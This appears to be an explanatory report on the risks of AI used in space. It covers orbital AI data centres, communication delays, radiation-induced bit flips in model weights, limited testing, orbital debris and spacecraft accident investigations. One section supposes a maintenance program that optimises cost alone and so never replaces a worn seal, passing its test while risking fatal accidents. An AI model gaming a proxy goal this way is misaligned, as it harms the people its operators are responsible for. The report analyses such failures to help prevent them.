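# Risks from Artificial Intelligence Used in Space

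## What AI does in space, and what would count as a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) in space is software that does tasks on or for a spacecraft that would otherwise need a person's judgement, such as choosing which photographs to send home, turning a satellite toward a target or planning a rover's route. Spacecraft have always been partly automated because operators on the ground cannot watch them every second. For most of that time, the automation followed rules that engineers had written out in full. Engineers have now begun to fly software that learns its behaviour from data, and several companies want to move the computers that run AI for customers on Earth into orbit. In November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite radio links, authorised SpaceX to build a network of up to one million computing satellites (SatNews, *FCC Authorizes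 SpaceX Starmind Constellation*, 2026).

Harm from these systems can come from unintended failure or from malicious use, in which someone uses or subverts a system to cause harm. Much of the evidence on both comes from older automated spacecraft and from calculations, because machine-learning systems have so far had only modest roles in orbit.

### How operators run a spacecraft

A satellite in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, is constantly falling, but it moves sideways so fast (about 7.6 km a second at 500 km altitude) that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as quickly as it drops. At that height, one orbit takes about 95 minutes. A single ground station, an antenna linked to a control room, has the satellite in view for perhaps ten minutes of an orbit, and on many orbits not at all.

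On a spacecraft, star trackers photograph the sky to work out which way the craft points, gyroscopes measure how fast it turns, and other sensors read battery charge and temperature. The onboard computer uses these readings to control heavy wheels, which turn the craft one way by spinning up the other way, and small thrusters, which change its orbit. A radio or laser channel called the command link carries instructions up and measurements down. Operators rarely steer in real time. They upload a timed list of commands, which the computer carries out while out of contact, and they check the results when contact resumes.

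If something breaks between passes, the spacecraft usually protects itself by entering safe mode. When a reading leaves its permitted range, for example because the battery has drained too far, the computer stops following its timed list of commands, switches off the instruments, turns the solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions with its radio on. Safe mode halts the mission's work to gain time, which helps a satellite that can coast for days without harm but not a lander forty seconds above the ground.

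A constellation is a group of satellites, now often thousands, that one operator runs as one system. The largest is SpaceX's internet network Starlink, with roughly 11,000 satellites, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). No staff could steer that many manually, so Starlink satellites detect close approaches to other objects and dodge them on their own.

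### Rules, learned behaviour and language models

Dodging and safe mode are examples of autonomy, a spacecraft's ability to choose and carry out actions without waiting for a human command. Autonomy does not require AI in the modern sense. In a rule-based system, engineers write the rules in advance, such as one that turns off the instruments when the battery falls below a certain charge. Anyone with the code can read and test those rules. Such systems fail mostly where the designers overlooked a case or got a number wrong.

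In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing out rules for it. To build a cloud detector, they show a program thousands of satellite images that people have labelled cloudy or clear, and adjust the numbers inside it until its answers match the labels. The finished program contains no explicit definition of a cloud. This method works for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as spotting a ship in haze. But an engineer can learn very little from reading the program about what it will do with an image unlike any it was trained on.

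The most established use of AI in space is sorting images in orbit. In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) described tests on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. It tilts to look about 500 km ahead along its track, and onboard software identifies the clouds in that view. Within 60 to 90 seconds, the satellite has either lined up a photograph of the ground below or skipped it. Defence firms want the same ability for other targets. In its defence news of 24 November 2026, SatNews listed a first in-orbit object-detection test by ARES Shield AI, aboard a D-Orbit spacecraft.

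In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error rather than from labelled examples. It tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result and shifts toward the actions that score well. A team at the University of Würzburg used this method to train a controller for a satellite's attitude, the direction it faces. On 30 October 2025, the controller turned the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation during a single pass. It had trained only in simulation, so its success showed that the simulator resembled the real satellite closely enough for a simple turn by an uncrewed craft.

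Language models are the newest of these systems. They are trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that turns its written output into actions and feeds the results back to it. An agent can turn a loosely worded goal into a plan that no engineer listed beforehand, which makes it useful but also the hardest of these systems to test in advance. On 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m across Mars along routes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth from orbital images and slope data. JPL's engineers ran the commands through a digital copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

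In the JPL and Würzburg cases, the learned component did one bounded job, and conventional software and human engineers did the rest. These cases are evidence that the technique works in limited use, but they provide little evidence of how a learned system would behave if it alone controlled a spacecraft for years.

### Data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre is a satellite or constellation whose main purpose is computing, chiefly for AI. The AI on CogniSAT-6 helps to run the satellite. In an orbital data centre, most of the AI would instead process work sent by customers on Earth and return answers, while flight software kept the satellites powered, pointed and clear of one another. A fault in the AI serving customers would not necessarily endanger a satellite, but a fault in the flight software could.

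The appeal of putting data centres in orbit is sunlight. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, reviewed the idea in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 28 April 2026. GAO notes that some low orbits offer nearly continuous solar power, and cites a Department of Energy projection that data centres will account for up to 12 percent of US electricity demand by 2028. Satellites would need no land or cooling water. They could also process pictures in orbit and send down only the useful parts. GAO considers this application closer to maturity than training large AI models in orbit.

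SpaceX has by far the biggest plan, a constellation of one million satellites now called Starmind. It applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026, describing the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the whole energy output of its star (FCC, 2026). The satellites would orbit at altitudes from 500 to about 1,002 km and are large, at 70 to 75 m (Szondy, 2026). They would pass data to one another and to Starlink by laser, with radio as a backup for commands if the lasers fail (Voice&Data, 2026). About 17,000 satellites operate today, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, so the complete constellation would increase the number roughly sixtyfold.

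The FCC's order of 25 November 2026 (DA 26-1273) sets four deadlines, which IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) lists. The last column below is calculated by division.

| Deadline | Satellites in service | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | about 140 a day |
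| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | about 685 a day |

SpaceX hopes to start well ahead of this schedule, with a first launch in the third quarter of 2027. As TechRadar noted, the approval covers only particular radio arrangements, and SpaceX must file further plans before it goes above 600 km.

Mediasat reports that Blue Origin, Google, Starcloud and Cowboy Space have also entered the field, and that Google and Starcloud have already launched experimental AI satellites. Cowboy Space wants 20,000 spacecraft, and Starcloud may eventually want 88,000, according to a headline carried by Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites*. GAO counted three applications to the FCC from US companies between January and April 2026, as well as projects in China, the European Union and Japan.

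### Will anyone build them?

The first doubt concerns heat. Air or water carries heat away from chips on the ground, but in a vacuum it can leave only as radiation. A surface radiates power P = εσAT⁴, where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin, σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units) and ε a measure of how well the material radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator). At 27 °C, or 300 K, each face of a good radiator emits about 410 watts per square metre, so a flat panel radiating from both faces would need an area of about 120 square metres to shed 100 kilowatts. Shedding a gigawatt, the scale of the largest data centres on Earth, would take about 1.2 square kilometres of panel, and somewhat more in practice because the panels also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth.

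Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and a critic of SpaceX's founder Elon Musk, cites "basic physical limits" of this kind in Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* and concludes that the project will not happen. The physics only partly supports his conclusion. Each kilowatt of heat requires a certain radiator area and weight, but hotter radiator panels reduce both steeply because the heat they emit grows with the fourth power of temperature. GAO judged the basic components mature but cooling at this scale unproven, and noted that the solar arrays would have to be larger than any flown by April 2026.

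The cost is harder to estimate. Every radiator and solar panel adds launch weight. Radiation in space also corrupts data and wears out hardware. Because there are hardly any ways to repair satellites in orbit, GAO expects that operators might retire data-centre satellites sooner than other kinds.

Starmind would also need a million satellites. Humanity has launched about 28,000 since 1957. Starship, the SpaceX rocket on which the plan depends, can carry at most 60 next-generation Starlink satellites, which last about five years, according to Mediasat. If both figures held for Starmind, which SpaceX has yet to show, keeping a million satellites in service would take 200,000 replacements a year, or about nine Starship flights every day. Starship carried 26 satellites on each of its two flights before the approval. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*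 (2026) quotes Amazon, which opposed the application, calling the project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon is building a rival satellite network and has its own reasons to say so, but the required launch rate also gives reason to doubt the plan.

A million satellites is best read as a legal ceiling and is a poor forecast, but even a tenth of that would be about nine times the size of Starlink.

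### Sorting the harms

The broadest published survey of the risks of using AI in space is *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence* (2023), by Richards, Cernev and colleagues. They separate unintended risks from malicious ones and consider how each could affect people on Earth, aboard space stations, and in future settlements on other worlds.

The unintended scenarios start from small technical faults. In one, a radiation monitor loses contact with the autonomous shield it should trigger, and everyone on a station takes a harmful dose. In another, a company tunes a maintenance program to cut costs and keep launches frequent, the program fails to account for wear on the equipment, and space tourists die. In a third, an untested system for deflecting asteroids misjudges one. In the malicious scenarios, attackers compromise AI-enabled satellites, or take over autonomous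 weapons in orbit and turn them on people below.

The article is a perspective, a type of journal paper that argues a position, and it doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. Its cases are mostly hypothetical, and the precedents it cites often don't involve AI. For example, it compares the maintenance program case to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which was caused by faulty seals. The article was published in June 2023, before the applications for orbital data centres. It is useful for identifying how AI in space could cause harm, but not for judging which risks matter most.

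Richards and colleagues also divide human oversight into three grades, which recur throughout this subject. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can veto it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the decision. The Perseverance drives had humans in the loop, while a satellite that dodges debris with nobody watching has humans out of the loop. Richards and colleagues call for firm limits on autonomy wherever an error could kill, especially in life support and weapons, but they concede that supervision also has limits once systems become very complex.

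It calls many of these outcomes catastrophic without giving a threshold, but the wider literature on global risk offers some. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković deliberately set no exact threshold, but they wrote that an event with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage falls short of a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage qualifies. Other authors set a much higher threshold, up to a tenth of the world's population. This report defines a catastrophe as harm to millions of people or more across the world, which is toward the upper end of the range Bostrom and Ćirković left open. Harm means death, injury, hunger or lasting ruin, so a week without satellite television would not count even if it affected millions.

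Too few people are in space for a global catastrophe to happen without harming people on Earth. A failure in orbit can harm them only through something on the ground, such as a service that depends on satellites or a military command that acts on satellite warnings, or through something falling to Earth. Each added step is another point where the failure could be stopped before it causes harm.

A local catastrophe is the death of most or all of the people in one station or settlement, however few they are. Stations need this separate measure because their crews are small. The International Space Station usually houses seven people and China's Tiangong three, so the worst accident possible on either today could kill everyone aboard and still kill fewer people than the crash of a small airliner. Settlements do not exist yet, so any claim about how AI might fail in one is conjecture, both about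 the machines and about how many people would depend on them.

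## Why mistakes are harder to catch and undo in space

Most of the faults that could harm a satellite or a settlement also occur in machines on Earth, where engineers can usually stop the machine, examine it and replace the broken part. In space, they often learn of a fault late and can rarely touch the hardware. Radiation causes additional faults, and a collision scatters fragments that can stay in orbit for centuries. But space is so empty, and objects in it move so predictably, that some mistakes are less dangerous there than on the ground.

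### Late and missing signals

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, taking 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Correcting a fault from Earth takes at least twice as long, because the bad reading has to arrive before operators can send a command. Signals to low Earth orbit take only milliseconds, and most of the delay comes from waiting for the satellite to pass over a ground station.

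Suppose a lander is one minute from touching down on Mars, 11 light-minutes from Earth, when its software misjudges its height and shuts off the engines. The lander crashes within the minute. The first sign of trouble reaches Earth about 10 minutes after the crash, and a command to restart the engines, even if sent immediately, would arrive 11 minutes after that. People on Earth therefore can't approve such a decision before it takes effect (in the loop) or override it in time (on the loop).

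Near the Moon, a person on Earth might barely have time to intervene. A radio signal takes at least 2.6 seconds to make the round trip, but relays and ground equipment add to the delay, and planners expect 5 to 14 seconds on the coming lunar missions. A lander that lost its engines while hovering would fall about 20 m in 5 seconds and about 160 m in 14, so supervision from Earth could help only while the lander was well above the surface.

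The Moon and the Sun can also block signals altogether. The crew of Artemis II lost contact for about 40 minutes when they flew behind the Moon in April 2026, a blackout NASA had planned for. Mars passes behind the Sun, as seen from Earth, about every 26 months, and charged particles around the Sun disrupt radio signals for days before and after. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* (McBrayer, Chai and Judd) calculates how long contact would fail during eight of these passages between 2034 and 2049. The average blackout lasts about 12 days if signals fail whenever Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, and about 20 days if they fail within 3 degrees. A relay spacecraft on Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of or behind Earth, could pass signals around the Sun, but it would add about five minutes to the one-way delay.

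Controllers lost NASA's MAVEN orbiter after a much shorter blackout in December 2025. Its readings were normal before it passed behind Mars, but fragments of radio data that NASA later recovered indicated that it had emerged in safe mode and spinning unusually fast. The spin probably drained its batteries over several hours, according to Space.com's *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*. Commands could have reached Mars in that time, but controllers could not re-establish contact. Investigators had not found the cause by June 2026, and NASA has not linked the loss to AI.

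Long delays matter much less for a spacecraft that can wait. Astronomers can predict decades ahead when Mars will pass behind the Sun, so operators put their robots into a planned safe mode and stop work until contact returns. A crew still needs air and food during 12 days without contact, as McBrayer and colleagues point out, so life-support software would have to keep working without help from Earth.

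Communication delays may even prevent some errors. In a research review, Karasinski (2025) describes a 2014 laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier in which teams with a delay took significantly longer to repair system failures, but teams without one may have been more likely to make the wrong repair. This is tentative evidence from one study, though it fits how engineers already operate Mars rovers, checking a plan on Earth before they send it.

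### How radiation changes a number

Fast charged particles from the Sun and from beyond the solar system constantly pass through spacecraft. When one crosses a chip, it knocks electrons loose. A memory cell stores a bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical state, and enough stray charge can flip the bit. Engineers call this a soft error because the chip isn't damaged and the cell will store the next value correctly. Radiation also wears chips out over years, as charge builds up in their insulating layers.

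The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. A common format uses 32 bits to store a number *w* as a sign *s*, an exponent *e* and a fraction, which sets a multiplier *m* between 1 and 2:

*w* = (−1)^*s* × *m* × 2^(*e* − 127)

Suppose that *w* is a weight, one of the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and that its value is 0.2. The computer stores this as 1.6 × 2⁻³, so *e* is 124. Single flips would have these effects:

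| Bit that flips | Value afterwards |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.19999999 |
| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.4 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

A neural network repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Changing a weight in the eighth decimal place makes no practical difference to the sum, but a weight of 6.8 × 10³⁷ outweighs every other term. Nearly all weights in a trained network are smaller than 2, which means their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 always makes the number enormous or invalid. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion more generally, finding that exponent flips dominate the error while the error from fraction flips stays bounded.

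*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this jump from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷ in practice. The researchers ran six small language models on a graphics processor and flipped bits in the values it was working on, rather than in the stored weights. About 78% of runs still gave the correct output after one random bit flip, but only about 14% did after eight.

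In the same study, flipping the highest exponent bit changed the output without warning in up to 24% of runs, compared with under 1% for low-order bits. Low-order flips still crashed about 17% of runs, because a processor also uses numbers as memory addresses, and a slightly wrong address can stop the program. In orbit, a crash is often better than an unnoticed wrong output, because the computer can detect the crash and restart.

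A bit flip in a temporary value spoils one calculation, but a flip in a stored weight affects every later answer until the computer reloads the model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 100 trials that each randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits in a small language model's weights, a very high rate. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but broke down in five. The paper traces representative breakdowns to weights that multiplied one unusually large input. A model can therefore pass many random tests and still have a few weights where a flip would make it break down.

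A language model bases each new word on the words it has already produced, so one corrupted step can turn everything after it into gibberish or, as *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) warns, into text whose meaning gradually drifts. Drift is more dangerous for a spacecraft because automatic checks can reject nonsense more easily than a plausible but wrong plan.

### AI chips in a proton beam

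The best public figures on how radiation affects a current AI chip come from Google, whose Suncatcher project is studying data centres in orbit. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put Google's Trillium AI chip in a proton beam on the ground. They expect a chip in their chosen orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, to absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. In the test, the attached memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they gave a single chip.

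Wear therefore looks manageable, but soft errors are a bigger problem. The chip produced a wrong result without warning about once per 17 rad of radiation. At the expected dose, that means about nine such errors per chip each year, or roughly one in 3 million answers if the chip gives one answer a second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this is probably acceptable for answering users' requests. They leave open how such errors would affect training, in which thousands of chips may share one long calculation. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 240 undetected errors a day, and any of them could pass into the model being trained.

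The test has limits. Cosmic rays include particles heavier than protons, and these can deposit more charge in a chip. A yearly average also hides solar storms, which can cause a burst of errors on many satellites at once. But commercial chips can almost certainly work in orbit for some time. *Space-CIM* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100, a chip that many data centres on Earth use, has already trained a small language model in orbit.

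Engineers have several defences against soft errors, each with a gap:

- **Error correction** stores extra check bits alongside the data, which let the computer find and reverse a single flip. It protects memory well, but most of the undetected errors in Google's test arose in the chip's processing circuits and the small memory built into them.
- **Voting** runs the same calculation on three computers and accepts the answer that at least two agree on. It catches errors in processing too, but it triples the hardware and power, and it cannot catch a programming mistake that all three computers share.
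- **Shielding** stops slower particles. The most energetic ones pass through, and every extra millimetre adds launch weight.
- **Radiation-hardened chips** resist flips by design. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind.

Operators do not need to protect every system equally. Flight software needs far less computing than customers' AI, so a builder could run it on radiation-hardened chips, use majority voting to correct errors, and accept occasional errors in the commercial chips that run the AI. A simple check can also reject absurd values such as 10³⁷ before they spread. In low Earth orbit, the Earth's magnetic field deflects many charged particles, though it is less effective near the poles. Radiation does cause faults, but engineers understand it well and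 can measure its effects before launch. Gaps in what an AI has learned are much harder to measure in advance.

### No repairs and few realistic tests

On Earth, technicians replace failed AI chips by hand. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say this is impractical in space and suggest launching spare chips instead. Spares can take over when chips fail one by one, but they don't help if they have the same design flaw as the chips they replace.

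Software is much easier to fix. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2 that sends up only the changed parts of a program and can restore the old version if the new one fails. The system cut transmission time by 57% on average, and every update in the tests arrived correctly. An operator could use the same method to replace a faulty AI model after launch, but only if the satellite has power, a working radio and a computer that can still accept commands. A bad update sent to a whole constellation could also cause a correlated failure, in which many machines fail together because they share software, data or a command link.

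Automatic protection, such as safe mode, can also make a problem worse. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) lists many erroneous actions by the onboard fault-management system among the causes of the spacecraft's loss.

Because repairs are so limited, engineers want to find every fault before launch. This is difficult with learned systems, which can fail through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions they were trained on and those they meet. For example, a lander might learn to recognise craters from pictures taken under a high Sun. Near the Moon's south pole, where the Sun barely clears the horizon, long shadows could look like craters and hide real ones. The program would still give an answer, possibly with high confidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach it to detect unfamiliar scenes. Conditions can also shift during a mission as cameras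 age and wheels wear.

Wang (2025) notes in *Space AI* that many AI methods were developed on Earth, where engineers have plenty of data and can easily maintain their systems. Richards and colleagues similarly point out that developers of self-driving cars can collect data on real roads, while developers of space systems get very few chances to test in the real environment.

A few successes are weak evidence that a system is reliable. If it fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A lander with a true failure rate of 26% would still succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten successful landings cannot rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, engineers would need about 3,000 straight successes under representative conditions, and nobody has landed on another world nearly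 that often. The learned controller's single successful turn on InnoCube is compatible with almost any failure rate.

A system can make thousands of attempts in simulation, but only under the conditions that the designers thought to include. Simulation works better for some space tasks than for driving, because orbit has no pedestrians or wet roads and a satellite's motion follows well-known equations. This helps explain why training in simulation was enough for InnoCube. Operators of large constellations also gain a lot of real experience from thousands of similar satellites. The shortage of tests is therefore most serious for landings, emergencies and new environments, where the same failure could also do the most harm to a crew.

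### High speed and lasting debris

Low orbits are only safe while satellites avoid one another, because even small objects hit with enormous energy. Two satellites that each travel at 7.6 km a second and cross at a right angle meet at about 10.7 km a second. An object's kinetic energy per kilogram is half its speed squared:

*E*/*m* = *v*²/2 = (10,000 m/s)²/2 = 50,000,000 J/kg

At 10 km a second, each kilogram of an object has 50 megajoules of kinetic energy, about twelve times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. A 10-gram bolt at that speed has as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car at about 93 km/h. Debris researchers usually expect a collision to break up a satellite completely if it delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite. By that rule, a 400-gram fragment moving at 10 km a second could destroy a 500-kg satellite.

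The energy of a collision depends on the objects' relative speed, so satellites in nearly the same orbit pose much less danger to each other. Google's design would place 81 satellites in a cluster, with some neighbours only 100 to 200 m apart, but they would drift past one another at well under a metre a second. A control error could still make two satellites bump and break a solar panel, but the collision would involve less than a joule of energy per kilogram.

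Fragments from a collision keep orbiting until the thin upper air slows them enough to fall. Air density drops steeply with height, so the time they take to fall rises just as steeply. The values below are approximate and assume average solar activity.

| Altitude | Air density compared with 400 km | Typical time before debris falls |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km | the same | about a year or less |
| 600 km | about 1/25 | several years to about 25 years |
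| 1,000 km | about 1/1,000 | a thousand years or more |

An active Sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which can shorten the time debris stays in orbit several-fold. Light, flat pieces also fall sooner than dense ones. But some fragments from a collision gain speed and climb into higher orbits, where they stay up longer than the satellites they came from would have.

Starmind is planned for altitudes of 500 to about 1,000 km. If a mistake created debris at the bottom of that range, the atmosphere would clear most of it within years, but debris at the top would stay in orbit for many generations unless people found a way to remove it.

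Space also limits the damage in some ways. Without air there is no blast wave, so an exploding satellite can harm another only if a fragment hits it. Satellites are usually many kilometres apart, and operators can often predict close approaches days ahead, which gives them time to move a satellite out of the way.

### Where the dangers combine

Radiation and limited testing make failures more likely in space, and high speeds and lasting debris make them more damaging. Signal delay and the lack of repairs mostly slow recovery, but when a fault does its damage before a signal can arrive, as in the Mars landing, recovery from Earth is impossible.

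Which of these problems apply depends on where a spacecraft operates. Designers of a Mars lander must allow for long delays and have few earlier landings to learn from, but a crash would harm only those aboard or nearby. In low Earth orbit, operators can usually regain contact within hours and have far more data, but one collision can endanger other people's satellites for decades. A spacecraft near Mars has to respond to a sudden emergency on its own. For satellites in low Earth orbit, designers can still require a person to approve slower decisions that affect many satellites at once, such as sending new software to a whole constellation.

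## How autonomous spacecraft go wrong by accident

An unintended failure is harm that nobody intended and no attacker caused. It can happen on an autonomous spacecraft in four ways. The software may pursue the wrong goal and cause harm by achieving it. It may act sensibly on wrong information, such as a false altitude. It may have correct information but respond wrongly. Or several components may each work as designed but cause harm by interacting.

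Real accidents often combine these failures, but each needs a different remedy. A better altimeter, for example, won't fix a program that has the wrong goal. Most of the well-documented cases began with a wrong picture of the spacecraft's situation. None of the spacecraft below used machine learning to steer, so any lessons for newer systems have to be inferred.

### A goal that leaves something out

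The maintenance program that Richards and colleagues imagine, which cuts costs and ignores wear, has a wrong goal. It is hypothetical, but simple arithmetic shows how it would fail. Suppose that changing a worn seal costs $1 million, that an accident costs $1 billion, and that the chance of the seal failing on its *k*th flight is *k* in 100,000. (These numbers are invented.) If the company changes the seal every *n* flights, the average cost per flight is:

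cost = $1,000,000/*n* + $5,000 × (*n* + 1)

The left-hand term is the price of new seals and the right-hand term is the expected cost of accidents. Their sum is lowest when the company changes the seal about every 14 flights. If a program counts only the price of seals, a larger *n* is always cheaper, so the program will never change the seal. The chance of an accident within 100 flights would then be about 5%. The program would not have malfunctioned, and it would pass a test of whether it cut maintenance costs.

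None of the investigated accidents below began with a wrong goal, partly because most flight software follows fixed steps and doesn't search for whatever scores best. Reinforcement learning does, so wrong goals could become a bigger risk as more spacecraft use it.

### When a sensor and an estimate disagree

In four accidents, the software calculated a position or movement that was badly wrong.

| Spacecraft | What the software calculated | What was true |
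|---|---|---|
| DART (2005) | 130 m from its target, moving away at 0.3 m/s | Hitting its target at 1.5 m/s |
| Hitomi (2016) | Turning at about 22 degrees an hour | Not turning |
| Schiaparelli (2016) | Below the ground | About 3.7 km up |
| ispace's first lander (2023) | At the surface | About 5 km up |

These errors share a mechanism. A spacecraft's computer keeps a running estimate of where the craft is and how it is moving. It predicts what the next sensor reading should be, compares that with the actual reading, and moves the estimate part of the way toward the sensor:

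new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

The number *K*, called the gain, sets how much weight the computer gives the sensor. At 0 the computer uses only its own prediction, and at 1 it uses only the sensor reading. Many programs also discard any reading that is too far from the prediction, because sensors sometimes produce nonsense. Engineers must choose these settings before they know whether the sensor or the estimate will fail.

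NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, or DART (a different mission from the 2022 asteroid impactor), was a $110 million test of whether a spacecraft could approach a satellite with no help from the ground, so its designers gave it no way to receive commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft's estimated and measured positions drifted so far apart that the software reset itself, discarding its estimate and starting again from the GPS receiver's readings. But the receiver's speed reading was off by about 0.6 m/s, so the new estimate drifted too, and the software reset itself about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

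Engineers could have caught this at several points. A software fix for the receiver fault existed, but the team had never installed it. The simulator they used before launch modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect. Late in development they had also lowered the gain and, under schedule pressure, skipped a proper test of the change. The investigators found that the original gain would have stopped the cycle.

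The bad estimates wasted fuel and pushed DART slightly off course. To switch on its accurate distance measurement, DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere 6.3 m in radius, 200 m behind the target, and it missed by less than 2 m. A laser sensor then gave it increasingly accurate readings of the target's direction but not its distance, so it lined up on the target and kept approaching. Its collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used position and speed from the same faulty estimate and could not prevent the crash. Ground staff had watched the fuel running down but had no way to intervene. Both spacecraft survived, and the target resumed operating after an automatic restart. The chief investigator, Scott Croomes, told reporters that "there was not one single cause", according to SpaceNews (2006).

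Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h. The lander then swung faster than its designers had expected, and its rotation sensor briefly reached its maximum reading. The software treated that reading as the true rotation rate and built up a large error in its estimate of which way the lander was facing.

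The radar altimeter was working correctly. But radar measures distance along a slanted beam, and the software has to convert that into height:

height = distance × cos(angle of the beam from vertical)

If the lander's estimated tilt is wrong enough to exceed 90 degrees, its cosine is negative, and so is the calculated height. A good radar reading therefore produced an altitude below the ground. The computer released the parachute early, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the instruments meant for use after landing. The lander hit the surface at about 540 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the inquiry blamed, among other things, too little computer modelling of the parachute's motion, and that it believed other checks could still have saved the landing. One simple check would be to reject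 a below-ground altitude if the lander was kilometres up a moment earlier.

A software check meant to reject faulty sensor readings caused the crash of the Japanese company ispace's first Moon lander in April 2023. As the lander flew over the rim of a crater, the ground below it dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault, discarded the correct readings and continued with its own estimate. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review, and its simulations had not covered the terrain along the new route well enough.

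Stricter checks would have helped Schiaparelli, whose software accepted an impossible value, but looser checks would have helped ispace's spacecraft, whose software rejected a true one. No threshold is right for both. When two sources disagree, a third, independent source is often enough to identify which is wrong. For this reason, the DART investigators recommended that future spacecraft of its kind carry a collision-avoidance sensor entirely separate from the main navigation sensors.

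Hitomi had a third source on board. It was an X-ray observatory on which Japan's space agency, JAXA, had spent ¥31 billion, or $286 million, according to Scientific American. Its gyroscopes measured rotation many times a second but drifted slightly, and a star tracker supplied slower, more reliable readings that let the software estimate the drift and subtract it. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs how this went wrong on 26 March 2016:

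1. Hitomi finished turning toward a new target, and the software restarted its estimate with a high gain so that observations could begin sooner. The high gain briefly exaggerated the drift. This had happened after earlier turns too, and further star readings had quickly corrected it.
2. This time the star tracker lost its lock almost at once, probably because it could see too few bright stars. The drift estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. By subtracting a drift that did not exist, the software calculated that a motionless satellite was turning.
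3. At that rate the calculated direction was wrong by a full degree in under three minutes. The star tracker recovered after about four. But the software discarded any star reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, so it went on rejecting the correct answer.
4. The software spun up a wheel to stop the imaginary rotation, which set the satellite really turning.

The Sun sensor could have exposed the error, because the solar panels soon pointed the wrong way, but the software did not use the sensor to calculate the satellite's attitude. JAXA found that the designers wanted more observing time, which was part of why they chose the high gain and decided against using Hitomi's second star tracker as an automatic backup. This resembles a wrong goal, except that people made the trade-off rather than a program.

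### A justified alarm and a wrong response

Hitomi could still have been saved at this stage. It was turning so slowly that a full rotation would have taken over 16 hours. But its wheels were absorbing more and more momentum, and the magnetic devices meant to remove that momentum did not work properly with the satellite facing the wrong way. Ground stations received data during three contacts after the fault began, all of which showed an abnormal attitude. During the last contact, nearly six hours after the fault began, the wheels held 112 of the permitted 120 units of momentum.

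A few minutes later the wheels reached their limit. The computer detected that they were no longer controlling the satellite and switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to stop any rotation and find the Sun. This mode did use the Sun sensor, along with backup gyroscopes, so the false drift estimate was probably no longer the problem. But the thruster settings were wrong, so the burns sped up the rotation instead of stopping it. JAXA calculates that the bases of the solar panels would break at about 150 degrees a second, or 25 turns a minute. Within roughly half an hour both panels had probably snapped off, along with the long boom that carried some of the instruments.

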